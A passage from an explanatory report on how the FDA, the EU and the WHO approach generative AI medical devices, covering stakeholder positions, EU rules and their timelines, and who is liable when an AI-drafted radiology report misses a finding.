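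The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is close to what the FDA had already suggested. Provider groups went further on responsibility and want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

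Business groups focused on the limits of the FDA's authority. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that the law does not define as a device. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access or discourage investment.

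Companies differ on how urgently they need rules. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, welcomed the paper and said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of regulations.

*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways. For generalist models, the College has the stronger case, because the existing process starts from an intended use and an older device for comparison, and a model that takes open-ended requests has neither.

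### European rules and the WHO's advice

European device law also starts from what a device is meant to do, which it calls the intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and an independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest. A generalist model that accepts any clinical request would be hard to keep out of class III.

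The EU Medical Device Regulation is clearer than American law about tools that hospitals build themselves. A hospital may make and use its own device if it does not transfer the device to another legal entity, has a suitable quality system and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Once a company sells a good drafting tool in Europe, a hospital will find it harder to justify its own.

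The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, for medical devices that a notified body must assess. The Act's rules take effect on different dates.

| European rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Devices, including medical software | Since May 2021; older devices must comply by the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
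| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation from the developers of base models | Since August 2, 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products | AI devices that need a notified body | August 2, 2027, in the Act as adopted; the European Commission proposed August 2, 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Defective products, now including software | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

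The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A month later it also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly, after complaints that manufacturers would face two overlapping sets of rules.

Europe already requires some of the disclosure that the FDA would make voluntary. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, with exemptions for some open models. The device maker receives this documentation, whereas an FDA master file would stay confidential between the model's developer and the agency.

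The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: guidance on large multi-modal models*, published in January 2024, is not legally binding. It recommends that governments assign an agency, if they have the resources, to assess and approve such models for healthcare, and that they require independent audits after large-scale release. It also recommends publishing the audits with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability, which would expose gaps like those researchers found in CheXzero.

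The WHO also advises developers to design these models for well-defined tasks that they can perform accurately and reliably. This advice is close to the opposite of the 2023 proposal, in which the user defines the task, but it fits the products that regulators have authorised since.

### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

If an AI-drafted report omits a collapsed lung, the radiologist signs it and the patient dies, the family could make three claims under American law.

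The family would have to show that the radiologist was negligent, meaning that a reasonably careful radiologist would have found the collapsed lung. By signing the report, the radiologist adopts it as their own, and the AI draft is not a defence by itself. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it could also be at fault for choosing an unsuitable tool, skipping local tests or setting a pace that left no time to check. In a claim against the maker, the family would argue that the product was defective or came without adequate warnings.

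The claim against the maker is often the hardest to win. The maker can argue that a trained professional made the final decision, and the family may struggle to show why a model left out a finding. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. FDA authorisation doesn't necessarily protect the maker. The Supreme Court has barred many state-law claims over devices that went through full premarket approval, but a 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block such claims, and most AI devices have only a clearance.

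Responsibility also depends on intended use. If the maker tested the model on adult chest X-rays and the doctor used it on a child's, the maker has a strong defence, and responsibility shifts towards the doctor and the hospital. A generalist product with a vague purpose would make responsibility harder to assign, and the doctor would have no reliable way to know which requests the maker had tested.

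The experiments on automation bias, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, support the provider groups' argument. A rule that puts all the responsibility on clinicians relies on them to catch the system's errors, which they often fail to do, and gives the maker little reason to reduce those errors.

Holding the vendor responsible for everything would also cause problems, because the vendor does not decide how many reports a radiologist must sign in an hour and may have no access to the patient records that would reveal a fault. Owens thinks that vendors should supply products that keep working, which she says is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. In practice, how responsibility is divided will largely depend on contracts, and a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a large technology company.

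The FDA can't decide malpractice lawsuits, because malpractice is mostly a matter of state law, but it can require makers to test their products, report failures and control updates. Those duties would also help injured patients by creating records of what the maker knew. RAPS reported that at a 2024 FDA meeting on generative AI devices, some of the agency's advisers doubted that accountability was the FDA's job and thought it might belong to manufacturers or health systems.

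Europe is moving more of the liability to makers. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. Makers also remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce. The supplier of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the developer of a base model. Claims against doctors stay under each country's own negligence law. The directive covers only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so courts have yet to apply it to a medical model.
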